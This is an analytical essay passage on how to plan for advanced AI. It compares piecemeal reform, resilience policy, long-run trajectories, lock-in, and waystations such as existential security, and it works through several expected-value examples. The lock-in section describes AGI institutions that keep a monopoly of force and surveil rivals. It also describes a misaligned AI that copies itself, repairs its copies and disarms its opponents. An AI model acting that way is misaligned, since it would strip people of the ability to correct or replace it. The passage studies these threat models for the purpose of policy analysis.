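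Pursuing the ideal is uncertain because people understand societies like their own much better than remote ones. According to the introduction, diverse groups can understand more remote societies, but their members then disagree about what they are looking for. Gaus mostly favors local improvements. He objects to giving up justice people could have now for an ideal they can barely understand and may never reach.

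Wiens (2017) warns against letting a metaphor define a subject. A thermostat is a useful model of how vaccination rates respond to disease rates, but someone who saw public health only in those terms would neglect budgets and local culture. The landscape metaphor could mislead people in a similar way, because it suggests that the ground stays fixed while a society moves across it. Reforms change what people want and which further reforms they will accept. New technology can also lower the peak a society stands on, which is part of what worries people about AI.

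### Five states in a row

A small example shows when a distant end should affect a decision. Five possible states of society are arranged in a row and are worth 3, 5, 4, 2 and 9. Society begins in the first and can move only to a neighbouring state. A piecemeal reformer moves from 3 to 5, then stops because the next state is worth only 4. Comparing neighbouring states does not reveal that a state worth 9 exists.

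Society can take the first step without knowing the end, because the step is an improvement whether or not anyone goes further. Here it also happens to lead towards the state worth 9, and Sen is right in this case. Simmons's problem appears if society begins in the third state, worth 4, because the better neighbouring state, worth 5, lies in the opposite direction from 9.

Suppose that society is in the state worth 5 and that planners know about the fifth state, which is worth 9. An attempt to reach it succeeds with probability *p* and otherwise leaves society permanently at 2. The average value of the attempt is 9*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 7*p*, which exceeds 5 only if *p* is greater than 3/7, or about 43%. If *p* is 60%, the attempt is worth 6.2, and a reformer who doesn't know about the fifth state misses a good opportunity. If *p* is 30%, the attempt is worth only 4.1, and even a planner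 with a perfect description of the fifth state should stay put, as a reformer who didn't know about it would.

The description often doesn't have to be precise either. If the far state is worth *V*, the attempt is better than staying when *V* is greater than 2 + 3/*p*. The planner only needs to know that the far state is worth more than 7 if the chance of success is 60%, or more than about 5.3 if it is 90%. A planner with a safe route can therefore work from a rough description of the destination. The value matters more on a dangerous route, and if the chance of success is below one in three, even a state worth 11 would not justify the attempt.

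The calculation uses the sizes of the numbers as well as their order, but Sen's method is only meant to provide the order. Estlund (2016), in *Just and Juster*, observes that a theory which placed the alternatives on a line from less just to more just would let people pursue greater "expected justice", even if it didn't specify where justice begins. A ranking alone would not be enough, because it could show that 9 is better than 5 and 5 better than 2 without settling whether a 50% chance of the best state is worth the risk.

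Better knowledge of the route can be valuable too. Suppose planners think *p* is equally likely to be 20% or 70%. The average is 45%, so an immediate attempt is worth 5.15, barely more than the 5 from staying. If they first do research that reveals the true figure, they will make the attempt if it is 70%, for an expected 6.9, and stay at 5 if it is 20%. Researching first is therefore worth 5.95. Gaus's point about remote societies is thus a reason to study them before attempting to reach one, provided the state worth 5 lasts until the research is finished.

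The example leaves out the people who live through the transition. Suppose the transition is certain to succeed but takes twenty years, during which life is worth an average of 3 a year instead of 5. The running total does not catch up with what it would have been without the transition until year 30, ten years after the transition ends, and someone who dies in year 15 is only worse off. Popper thought every generation had a claim not to be made unhappy where people could avoid it, and an average over all the years does not show whose claim the planners overrode.

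The threshold also depends on failure being permanent and on society being able to stay at 5. If society could return from 2 to 5 and try again, a patient planner would accept much worse odds, which is one reason irreversible steps need separate treatment. If the current state will decline to 3 whatever anyone does, an attempt is worthwhile once *p* exceeds 1/7.

### The piecemeal case about AI

The best-known piecemeal position on AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, which Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant, and they reject the picture of AI as a separate, superintelligent species. They describe a world in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025, people still control it, and a growing share of jobs consists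 of controlling it. They do not try to predict further, arguing that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like but could not have predicted computers.

They therefore picture a stage of the transition but not its destination. They defend stopping there largely on the grounds that society will have time to look again. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, deciding to adopt them and spreading them through the economy, and they expect delays at each step. Factory owners took decades to benefit from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5%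 of working hours.

Their main policy is resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage from shocks that nobody can predict in detail. Popper's engineer fights evils that people already suffer, so resilience is a more anticipatory kind of piecemeal reform. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
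- building the capacity to govern AI, for example with research funding, transparency rules and technical experts in government
- direct defences that help in any future, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers
- measures that help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as open models and competition among developers.

They call the measures in the first three groups "no regret" policies, meaning policies that would help whatever happens with AI. A government can start them without choosing a destination, just as the reformer in the row can move from 3 to 5 without knowing about 9. This is probably the strongest part of their case, since people with opposed views of the future can support the same whistleblower law for different reasons, as Lindblom's liberals and conservatives did with pensions.

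Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject a calculation with *p* in it. They argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because nobody has a set of similar past events or a precise model of the process, and that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They want policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind those policies are wrong. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that others can reasonably reject. They treat gathering evidence as a major goal of policy.

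People who favour a grand plan also have good reason to support resilience, because better defences make ambitious plans less dangerous. In the five-state example, suppose that resilience raises from 2 to 4 the value of the state in which a failed crossing strands society. The attempt is then worthwhile when *p* exceeds 1/5, instead of 3/7.

To assess the measures in the fourth group, unlike the others, planners need some view of where AI is going. If many organisations hold powerful open models, no company or government can easily dominate the rest, and defenders can find weaknesses in their own systems. But if those models could be developed into something beyond human control, releasing them openly spreads the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the conflict is inescapable and that compromise between the two views is unlikely to work. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously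 while becoming more prepared to change course. Simmons would object that a government cannot tell whether such a step is progress until it knows more about the route.

They are equally sceptical of the main alternative, nonproliferation, which means limiting the number of organisations that can obtain powerful AI. Enough people already know how to build these systems that enforcement would become increasingly intrusive. Nonproliferation would also concentrate the market, and a flaw in one widely used model would then affect every product built on it. Their fear of concentrated control resembles Popper's.

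### Whether resilience depends on slow change

One objection is that this approach works only if AI changes society slowly enough for governments to notice and correct their mistakes. If the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are right, change may be too fast for that.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered part of the objection in September 2025, in a guide published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They expect slow effects even if AI systems improve quickly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. A company may invent a better system quickly, but hospitals still have to test it and workers still have to learn to use it. They said the same about recursive self-improvement. An AI system does not gain access to a laboratory or permission to treat patients by redesigning itself, and they think people should keep such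 limits where the system cannot change them.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not show that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies. It still accepts that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that if AI is abnormal, the West has even more reason not to slow its defensive work while adversaries speed up their attacks. Someone can therefore support particular defences without accepting Narayanan and Kapoor's whole theory.

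The journalist Derek Thompson raised a more specific problem in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agrees that AI is affecting jobs slowly, but he does not think its dangers are those of a normal technology, because new abilities emerge that even its developers did not expect. He is therefore willing to let governments stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. A criminal can use a powerful hacking tool without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to reorganise around AI.

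Kapoor and Narayanan accept that last point. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they explain that their argument about misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more and on how well society has prepared, and that it never depended on slow adoption. Their main example is software that searches automatically for security flaws. For years, such tools have worked at a scale no human can match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, often with better access to the systems they were testing, and software became safer. Earlier in the internet's history, fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites, but that period passed without a ban on computers.

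They add that restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI only briefly. They estimate that openly available models are only months behind the most capable ones, so a government that relies on keeping AI scarce has to prepare for it to become widely available. They do not rule out every restriction. They think testing before release could give defenders a head start, and they regard American export controls on chips as a modest measure. But the more a policy acts on harms that have not happened, burdens people who did not cause them, or bypasses normal lawmaking, the stronger the justification they want for it.

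This is a good reply to the claim that resilience depends on slow adoption. But resilience still depends on time, because schools, hospitals and power grids have to install their defences before an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that many of these are poorly defended, and that the federal government has done little even where both sides agree on what to do. They blame a political system that makes it too easy to block action, and warn that governments that fail to prepare may have to take more drastic measures later. Resilience can cope with fast progress in AI only if defenders also move fast, and the record they describe so far is discouraging.

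Their reply also deals mainly with people who misuse AI. A company that uses AI to build better AI can adopt each new system internally right away, without waiting for the rest of the economy. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2025 that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, but they conceded in a footnote to the September guide that they are more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves it. They also expect that if their view is wrong, it will be wrong as a whole, because its parts support each other.

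Their advice to be ready to change course is therefore very important, but it is the part they have developed least. They are building a leaderboard of AI agents into an early-warning system, which could show policymakers that the trajectory has changed. Policymakers would still need to know which measures to drop and what to do instead. Some measures would be hard to reverse, since nobody can recall every copy of an open model once its developer has published it. A government that wants to be able to change course therefore has to examine at least one alternative before it takes measures that are hard to reverse.

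## Which futures can last: long-run trajectories and lock-in

The five-state example assumed that some states last. Writers on the long-run future try to work out which states would. This matters for bad states as well as good ones, because a bad state that lasts may do more harm than a worse one that people soon escape.

### Sorting futures by whether they persist

Nick Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009) sorts possible futures into four families: human extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls apart and rebuilds. In a plateau, technology stays at today's level or rises somewhat and then stops. Bostrom uses "posthumanity" for a level of technology or wealth that radically changes the human condition, for instance through far longer lives or a far larger population. People could reach it without altering their bodies.

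These families leave out nearly everything a blueprint would contain, including who governs. Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, thinks such broad features may be easier to predict in the long term than in the short term. For example, we may not know where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but still expect her to have arrived after five hours. This need not conflict with Gaus's view that people understand nearby societies best, because Gaus was writing about how just a society would be, which Bostrom's families do not cover.

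Extinction is permanent by definition. Bostrom doubts that recurrent collapse could go on forever, because its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that saw the danger and tried to prevent it, yet never kill everyone. Each cycle also brings some chance that a civilisation will reach posthumanity or die out.

For a plateau to last, something must stop technology from advancing. The laws of physics seem to allow much more than people can do now. Difficulty would only delay progress, provided people can divide the work into feasible steps. Humanity could decide to stop, but the ban would have to cover every country and every underground laboratory and stay in force for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom adds that the surveillance or mind control needed to enforce such a ban might itself change human life so much that the result would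 count as posthuman. He still thinks a plateau is more likely to last than a cycle of collapses, since a very stable political system could use surveillance to preserve the status quo.

These arguments rest on Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funding one field ahead of another would change when a capability arrives but not whether it does. He later called the end of this process technological maturity, when productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. New inventions would then no longer threaten to upset a society's institutions, so whatever institutions it has when it reaches maturity could become much more durable.

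Those institutions may be bad. Bostrom points out that having a capability does not determine how people will use it, or whether they will use it at all. He defines an existential disaster as a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and he counts a sufficiently horrible global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow as one, even if humans survive under it.

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, use four classes that overlap only partly with Bostrom's:

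- status quo trajectories, in which civilisation stays broadly as it is
- catastrophe trajectories, in which one or more events do it great harm
- technological transformation, in which a breakthrough puts it on a fundamentally different course
- astronomical trajectories, in which it spreads beyond Earth.

One future can belong to several classes, since a breakthrough in AI could lead to catastrophe or to the settlement of space.

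Baum and colleagues think the status quo is unlikely to last. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a few hundred million to a few billion years, and major extinction events have been frequent enough that today's civilisation would probably not survive for a billion years. Farming and industry have also transformed society before, and technology is changing quickly now. The argument about the Sun is the most certain but has no practical use for a planner, who would gladly accept an end state that lasted only a million years. The argument from rapid change matters much more for decisions today, but it is vaguer because, as Baum and colleagues admit, people can disagree about whether today's civilisation is a continuation of the one 30 years ago.

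Bostrom finds it hard to think of a plausible collapse that people would survive but that would permanently prevent them from rebuilding. Baum and colleagues are less confident that survivors would rebuild fully. They expect farming to return in most cases, because survivors would know that it works and would have crops that earlier farmers improved over thousands of years. But industry developed independently only once, in Britain, and China, Greece, India and Rome all had advanced farming societies without developing it. Survivors could salvage steel from ruined cities, but earlier generations would have burned the cheapest fossil fuels. Their tentative sketch gives a society that loses industry about even odds of ever recovering it. If they are right, a world of farmers could be a lasting state, and Bostrom's case against a low plateau is weaker than it looks. A planner should then allow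 for the possibility that a collapse is permanent even if most people survive it.

### The arithmetic of persistence

Suppose a state of society has the same chance *h* of ending in every period. To last *n* periods it has to survive each one, so its chance of lasting that long is (1 − *h*)^*n*. If the risk is 1% a century, the chance of lasting 100 centuries is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The average duration is 1/*h*, or 100 centuries in this case.

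If the risk of leaving an end state is 1% per century, that state has practically no chance of lasting a million years. For an even chance, the risk would have to be about 1 in 14,400 per century. Anyone who proposes a permanent end state is therefore claiming that the risk of leaving it is either extremely small or falling.

The formula assumes that *h* never changes, so it cannot represent a falling risk. Bostrom gives several reasons why the risk of extinction might fall after a critical phase of perhaps a few centuries. A civilisation that has survived the creation of superintelligence could use it to foresee and avoid other dangers. With self-sustaining colonies around other stars, no single disaster could reach everyone. And a technology bound to destroy civilisation would probably have done so soon after people developed it.

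A falling risk makes permanence possible only if it falls quickly enough. Suppose the risk is 20% in the first century and halves every century after that. The chance of surviving one century is 80%, two centuries 72%, and forever about 65%. Now suppose the risk falls more slowly, from one in five to one in six, then one in seven, and so on. The chance of surviving *n* centuries is then 4/(*n* + 4), which is under 4% after 100 centuries and approaches zero. In general, some chance of lasting forever remains only if the risks of all future centuries have a finite sum. Bostrom relies on this point when he argues that recurrent collapse must eventually end unless the chance of breaking the cycle falls to zero fast enough.

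The formula also assumes that planners know *h*. Suppose they think the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9% a century. The average is still 1%, but the chance of lasting 100 centuries is now 53%, because a society facing the lower risk would probably survive that long. If society survives, the planners can be about 86% confident that the lower figure was right. Long survival is some evidence that a state is durable, but only while conditions stay much the same. Humanity's survival of volcanoes and asteroids over tens of thousands of years is almost no evidence of how well it would survive superintelligence.

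### A temporary state with two exits

The survival formula treats all endings alike, but planners care about where society goes next. Suppose society is now in a temporary state that eventually leads to one of two absorbing states, meaning states it never leaves. One is good and the other is bad. Each decade, society has a chance *g* of moving to the good state and a chance *b* of moving to the bad one.

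Let *P* be the chance that society eventually ends in the good state. Society can reach that state this decade, with chance *g*, or stay in the temporary state, with chance 1 − *g* − *b*, and face the same prospects next decade. So *P* = *g* + (1 − *g* − *b*)*P*, which simplifies to *P* = *g*/(*g* + *b*). The temporary state lasts 1/(*g* + *b*) decades on average.

| Temporary state | Chance of good exit per decade | Chance of bad exit per decade | Average duration | Ends well |
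|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 3% | 2% | 20 decades | 60% |
| Less pleasant | 2% | 0.5% | 40 decades | 80% |
| Pleasant, with all change slowed by half | 1.5% | 1% | 40 decades | 60% |

The less pleasant state has a smaller chance of success each decade but is more likely to end well eventually, because its risk of ending badly is so much lower. If the final outcome matters most, a planner who compared the two states only by how people live in them, or only by how soon they might lead to something better, would choose the wrong one. The same reasoning lies behind proposals for a "long reflection", in which humanity would work out its values before doing anything irreversible.

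The improvement brings early losses that take a long time to make up. Suppose that life is worth 5 a decade in the pleasant state, 3 in the less pleasant one, 9 in the good absorbing state and 0 in the bad one. A society that starts in the less pleasant state can expect to be worse off for about the first 320 years, and its expected cumulative value does not catch up for about 750 years. People who give the distant future full weight should accept this trade, but someone who cares mainly about the next ten generations would refuse it, even if they knew more about the end state.

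The bottom row of the table shows a policy that slows everything equally. It doubles the time society spends in the temporary state but leaves the odds at 60%, because the good and bad exits both become half as likely. Slowing AI development therefore improves the final outcome in this model only if it reduces the likelihood of the bad exit more than that of the good one, or if people use the extra time to improve the odds.

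Suppose a century of research would cut the chance of a bad exit to 0.5% a decade and leave the chance of a good exit at 3%. Without a treaty to slow these exits, society has a 40% chance of leaving the temporary state before the research is finished, and it ends well about 75% of the time. If a treaty halves the chance of each exit during that century, society is more likely to still be in the temporary state when the research is finished, and it ends well about 80% of the time. This gain of five percentage points would shrink or disappear if the treaty also held back the research.

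Slowing down can also cause a permanent loss. Baum and colleagues compare a civilisation that begins exponential growth now with one that begins later. If both eventually reach the same size limit, for instance because resources run out, the delay does not change their final size. If growth never stops, or stops at a fixed date, the later civilisation is always smaller. If size doubles every century, starting a century later leaves it half as large at any given date. Whether such a limit exists is therefore one detail of the end state that affects decisions now, and a planner who knows only that the end state is "good" does not have it.

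The model's weakest assumption is that absorbing states exist. Extinction is the clearest example of such a state. Bostrom allows that a posthuman civilisation could fall back into a human condition, though he thinks the yearly chance of this might decline. If the good state has even a 0.1% chance per decade of ending in extinction, and that chance never falls, extinction will eventually follow, after 10,000 years on average. Reaching the good state would still be a great achievement, but planners should not describe it as permanent.

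If people can also escape from the bad state, the first outcome may not matter in the long run. Suppose a free world has a 0.1% chance per decade of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 0.3% chance per decade of becoming free. In the long run, the world is free 75% of the time, whichever way it started. Any advantage from starting free shrinks by 0.4% each decade, so about two thirds remains after a thousand years and 2% after ten thousand. Someone who believes that choices made this century will shape the world in a million years has to explain what would bring both chances close to zero.

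### How AI could make a state last

Lock-in means fixing values, institutions or a distribution of power so firmly that later generations cannot change them. Rulers have long wanted this and have mostly failed. In 221 BC the first emperor of China declared that his dynasty would last ten thousand generations. He died eleven years later, his ministers manipulated the succession, and rebels overthrew the dynasty within about fifteen years of its founding.

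Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), argue that AGI could remove the usual causes of such failures. They think an institution run by AGI systems could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if the main economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They claim that this would be feasible, not that it is likely or that anyone should do it.

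The argument starts with the preservation of values. A founder's wishes usually fade because the founder dies and successors interpret the written rules to suit themselves. Computers could store a far more detailed record of what the founders wanted, possibly including digital copies of human minds. AGI systems that understood the record could apply it to cases the founders never imagined, and a faithful copy of a founder could explain what a rule was meant to do.

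Records also decay, and computers use error correction to deal with this. Suppose that three machines each store the same digit, and that each copy has a 1% chance of being corrupted each year. Once a year the machines compare copies and restore whichever digit the majority holds. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies fail in the same year, and the chance of that is about 0.03%. With nine copies the chance falls to about one in 80 million. Adding copies is cheap, so engineers can make the risk as low as they like, provided the failures are independent. Storing the copies in different places prevents a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

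An institution with perfectly preserved values can still lose power. Human rulers depend on soldiers and officials who may disobey, but AGI systems could replace those people. These systems could also watch for conspiracies on a scale no human police force could manage, and stop rivals before they became dangerous. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that only worldwide catastrophes or deliberate action by intelligent opponents could interrupt such an institution, and that it could protect itself against most of these threats too.

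An AGI institution with a monopoly of force might be able to enforce a permanent, worldwide ban on new technology, which partly answers Bostrom's doubts about such a ban. The resulting world would hardly be a plateau in his sense, since AGI would already have transformed it, but a society's values and rulers can stay fixed even while its technology keeps changing.

MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing against the view that, apart from extinction, the effects of present choices will fade over time. He also relies on technological maturity, and he adds several mechanisms of lock-in. Rulers who do not age would not need successors. People who can modify their own minds could make themselves permanently loyal to a cause. Whoever designs new kinds of beings could choose what those beings will value, and could create enough of them to outnumber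 everyone else. And if a settled star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, the first group to arrive may be able to keep it indefinitely.

Several of these mechanisms work without a dictator. Ten groups could each settle their own region of space with their own fixed values, creating a varied world that nobody could reform. The mechanisms can also preserve good or bad systems, since the same AGI guardians could protect a tyranny or a constitution that guarantees free debate. This makes them tempting to someone who has found a good end state and wants to show that it would last. But the guardians would also preserve any moral mistake the founders had made, and on MacAskill's own reading of past utopias, the founders probably will have made one.

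### How far to trust the case for durability

Error correction protects a record, but it does not guarantee that machines will keep acting on the record in the same way. In *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, a forum discussion about whether people can keep AI under control, one participant suggested that an aligned AI could design a successor with enough error-correcting codes to remain uncorrupted almost until the end of the universe. Another replied that this attributes "a magical quality to error correction code, across levels of abstraction". The reply is brief and not fully argued, but it identifies a real gap. A computer can check that a stored digit is still a 1, but it has no comparable test for whether "respect human dignity" still means what it meant a thousand years ago.

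How much this matters depends on how AGI systems store their goals. If a system's goals are in a file separate from everything else it learns, engineers can preserve them by keeping the file unchanged. Today's neural networks have no such file. Training shapes a system's goals and abilities together, so further learning may change both.

The institution could try to keep its guardians from drifting by storing the original system, starting a fresh copy every year, and asking the copy to review what the older ones have decided. This would work well against slow, random drift, but less well if the original has a hidden flaw, because every fresh copy would have it too, and a thousand identical reviewers might all approve the same mistake. The calculation with nine copies depended on the copies failing independently, which identical minds do not do. Using different kinds of AI systems could make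 failures more independent, but the institution would then need a way to settle their disagreements, and that procedure could itself drift or fail.

Extra safeguards can also create new dangers. Bostrom cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in *Normal Accidents* that adding safety mechanisms to a complex system makes it more complicated and so gives it more ways to fail. For example, a site that hires more guards runs a greater risk that one of them will help an attacker. Bostrom was discussing whether technology might hit a barrier of complexity, and he wasn't convinced that it would. Perrow's argument is stronger for a world government of machines that has to work for a million years, because a single breakdown in its monopoly of force could end it.

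Rivals could also undermine lock-in, because competition may favour groups that give up values that put them at a disadvantage. This is one reason the strongest claims in *AGI and Lock-In* assume an institution that already dominates the world. Getting the main powers to agree to create such an institution would be harder than securing most of the treaties that AI planners now propose. A single company or state could instead seize control by force, but it would have to hold power against everyone else while still building its system of guardians.

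Nobody yet knows how to give an AI system a chosen set of values and be sure that it has them. This makes a deliberate lock-in less likely to preserve what its founders want. It does much less to prevent lock-in of any kind, because an AI system with the wrong goals would have the same reasons to copy itself, repair its copies and disarm its opponents. The values that lasted might then be ones that no human had chosen.

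The evidence for durability is therefore uneven. Engineers already know how to preserve data and can test their methods. Claims about loyal machine governments are extrapolations about systems that nobody has built, over periods too long to observe. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make a strong case that familiar causes of political change, such as the death of rulers and the disloyalty of troops, could disappear, but they do much less to show that no new causes would replace them.

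Planners should take lock-in seriously even if they reject the longest of these time spans. A dictatorship with a 3% chance of falling each decade lasts about 330 years on average and has a 74% chance of surviving its first century. Its rulers would need reliable surveillance and obedient security forces for a few generations, but no trillion-year archive. A planner choosing a waystation should therefore check, before AI systems can supply those two things, how easily some group could use the waystation to acquire them.

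## Aiming at a direction or a waystation

If advanced AI could make mistakes permanent, planners have a reason to distrust blueprints, because society might never escape a bad one. Solving problems one at a time carries the same danger, since any small step could turn out to be permanent. Some writers therefore look for an approach in between. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues recommend directions in which policy should move from wherever it stands now. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill recommend reaching a safe intermediate state and choosing the destination from there.

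### Directions without a destination

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, wanted to give advice that people with very different politics could use. They start from what a person already believes and ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change it. If *X* is the weight that someone places on economic equality today, and *Y* is the special circumstances of the transition, then the advice is a function, *f*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*X*), that gives the weight equality should have in those circumstances. The advice might be to add something to *X*, or to worry about different kinds of inequality. It resembles a vector field, which in mathematics attaches an arrow to every point in a space. The points are political positions, and each arrow shows which way a person who holds that position should move.

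The method is useful only if the arrows form a pattern. If superintelligence gave socialists and libertarians unrelated reasons to change their minds, *f* would be a lookup table with a separate entry for every ideology. Bostrom and colleagues also leave out changes that nobody would want everyone to make. For example, the transition might give two countries stronger reasons to attack each other, but "attack each other more" would be bad advice for both.

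When Bostrom and colleagues wrote, paying everyone on Earth $40,000 a year would have cost more than twice the world's annual output. If the economy grew 50- to 75-fold, it would cost 5% of output. A person who cares only a little about strangers would refuse the first bill but could easily agree to the second, so nearly everyone has a reason to move towards guaranteeing some minimum. Bostrom and colleagues call this slight generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. In a world that rich, raising giving from nothing to 0.1% matters much more than raising it from 0.1% to 10%.

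They derive twelve desiderata, or desirable features of policy, in this way:

| Desideratum | What it asks for | Special circumstance behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence eventually, and useful products soon | AI could expand production very far and very fast |
| AI safety | Affordable methods for making AI behave as intended, and caution in using it | The risk of extinction may not be small |
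| Conditional stabilisation | Drastic control in time, if the alternative is catastrophe | Doomsday weapons may become cheap, and races reward recklessness |
| Non-turbulence | Political systems that adapt without chaos | Change may outpace laws and treaties |
| Universal benefit | A share for everyone exposed to the danger | People bear the risk without having agreed to it |
| Epsilon-magnanimity | A tiny fraction of resources for causes to which only cost stands in the way | Vast wealth makes generosity cheap |
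| Continuity | No needless concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power | AI may replace labour, and its first developer may dominate |
| Mind crime prevention | No mistreatment of sentient digital minds | Such minds may be numerous, unfamiliar and invisible |
| Population policy | Coordinated decisions about creating new beings | Digital minds could multiply very quickly |
| Wisdom and technical understanding | Decision-makers who can think a new situation through | Customary assumptions may stop working |
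| Speed and decisiveness | Fast global decisions, or a way to slow AI down | Events may move faster than diplomacy |
| Adaptability | Rules and norms that people can revise | AI that can persuade anyone of anything would make consent meaningless |

Population policy is one of the less familiar entries. If digital minds could vote and copy themselves, a party could create its own voters. Society would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or accept that whoever can pay for the most copies wins. People who disagree about almost everything else in politics would want to settle this before the first such election.

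The desiderata do not specify how far to go in each direction, however, and some of them conflict. Stabilisation may need what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, while continuity requires avoiding more concentration of power than necessary. The desiderata do not settle how much of one a government should give up to get the other. In *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader on the forum LessWrong also wondered how many of the important desiderata the list contains, and why anyone should draw one up so early. Bostrom and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete, and they leave concrete proposals to later work.

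The list is also less neutral than the method suggests. Its first entry favours building superintelligence eventually, so it offers little to people who think nobody should. Bostrom and colleagues assume that superintelligence will arrive, which is fair enough for their purpose, but a planner who is still deciding whether to allow it needs another argument. A planner who has only directions to follow also can't know when to stop. To decide how much stability is enough, the planner has to describe a condition that would be good enough to pause in.

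### Safety first, then reflection

Ord describes such a condition in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about risks that could permanently destroy humanity's potential. He proposes three stages, the first of which is to reach existential security, a state in which the risk of such a catastrophe is low and stays low. He thought humanity was far from this state, since he put the risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. Reaching it would require both dealing with today's dangers and creating institutions that keep new ones from building up.

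The second stage is the long reflection, in which people who are safe from calamity work out what kind of future would be best. In the third stage, they act on their conclusions and try to fulfil humanity's potential.

The stages come in this order because waiting a few centuries would lose little if civilisation could last for millions of years, whereas extinction, or the wrong choice of a permanent system, would be irreversible. On Ord's view, planners can therefore start work on the first stage without knowing how the second will turn out. He does not expect everyone to spend the long reflection doing philosophy. He also thinks humanity could begin the third stage before settling every question, provided people were confident enough of the general direction before each irreversible step.

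### Why survival may not be enough

Ord puts survival first. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that improving the future, given survival, is roughly as important. Let *S* be the probability that humanity avoids a catastrophe that destroys nearly all the value of the future. Let *F* be the average value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a share of the best that people could feasibly achieve. If the future is worth about zero after a catastrophe, its expected value is *S* × *F*.

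MacAskill uses an 80% chance of survival and an average value for surviving futures of 10% of the best feasible future, figures close to his own views. The expected value is then 0.8 × 10%, or 8%. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%. Keeping survival at 80% and raising the average value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would have the same effect. If surviving futures were all perfect, the expected value would be 80%, a gain 36 times as large as the gain from certain survival.

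Survival is worth so little in this example because the average future that follows it is poor. In general, a gain of one percentage point in *F* is worth *S*/*F* times as much as the same gain in *S*. With MacAskill's numbers the ratio is 8, but if surviving futures were worth 50% on average, it would be only 1.6. The argument thus depends mostly on the claim that futures which look successful would still fall far short.

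Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, defend that claim with a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that does not harm others. War has ended and nature has recovered. This world could still have a serious flaw that few of its inhabitants notice. It might treat sentient digital beings as property, or ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural. It might stay small when a larger civilisation would have contained billions of times as much happiness. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that such factors multiply. If the value of the future is the product of ten factors and society achieves 80% of what is possible on each, the result is 0.8^10, or about 11% of the possible value. A single factor at 10% would reduce the result to 10% even if the other nine were perfect.

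Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value through gambles, so a future is worth 10% of the best if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who values the common-sense utopia at 10% should therefore give up a guarantee of it for an 11% chance of the best future, even though everyone would otherwise die soon. Many people would see this as a reason to value that utopia much more highly, which would weaken the argument. They admit that their view is not intuitively obvious, and MacAskill says elsewhere in the series that he doesn't want readers to abandon common sense for abstract reasoning.

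MacAskill regards tractability as the strongest objection to his argument. His calculation compares the sizes of two problems, but not how hard they are to solve. Suppose that one project cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 19%. A rival project would match it by raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 10.125%. But if only one in a hundred such projects has any lasting effect, the successful one has to add 12.5 points, more than doubling the value of those futures. Its sponsors would also struggle to find out whether it had worked, because nobody can measure a change in the average value of the next million years. MacAskill therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable.

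The objection is weaker when a measure would be worth having anyway. *How to make the future better* recommends that armed forces buy their AI from more than one provider, that several branches of government oversee it, and that citizens have superintelligent advisers. A voter with no opinion about the far future could support all three as protection against a dictator.

If MacAskill is right, planners need more than a list of outcomes to avoid, because most futures that avoid them would still lose most of what was possible. But he also believes that people have almost no idea what the best futures would look like, so planners would have no way to identify a good destination. He wants them to aim for a society that is likely to find one.

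### Viatopia in detail

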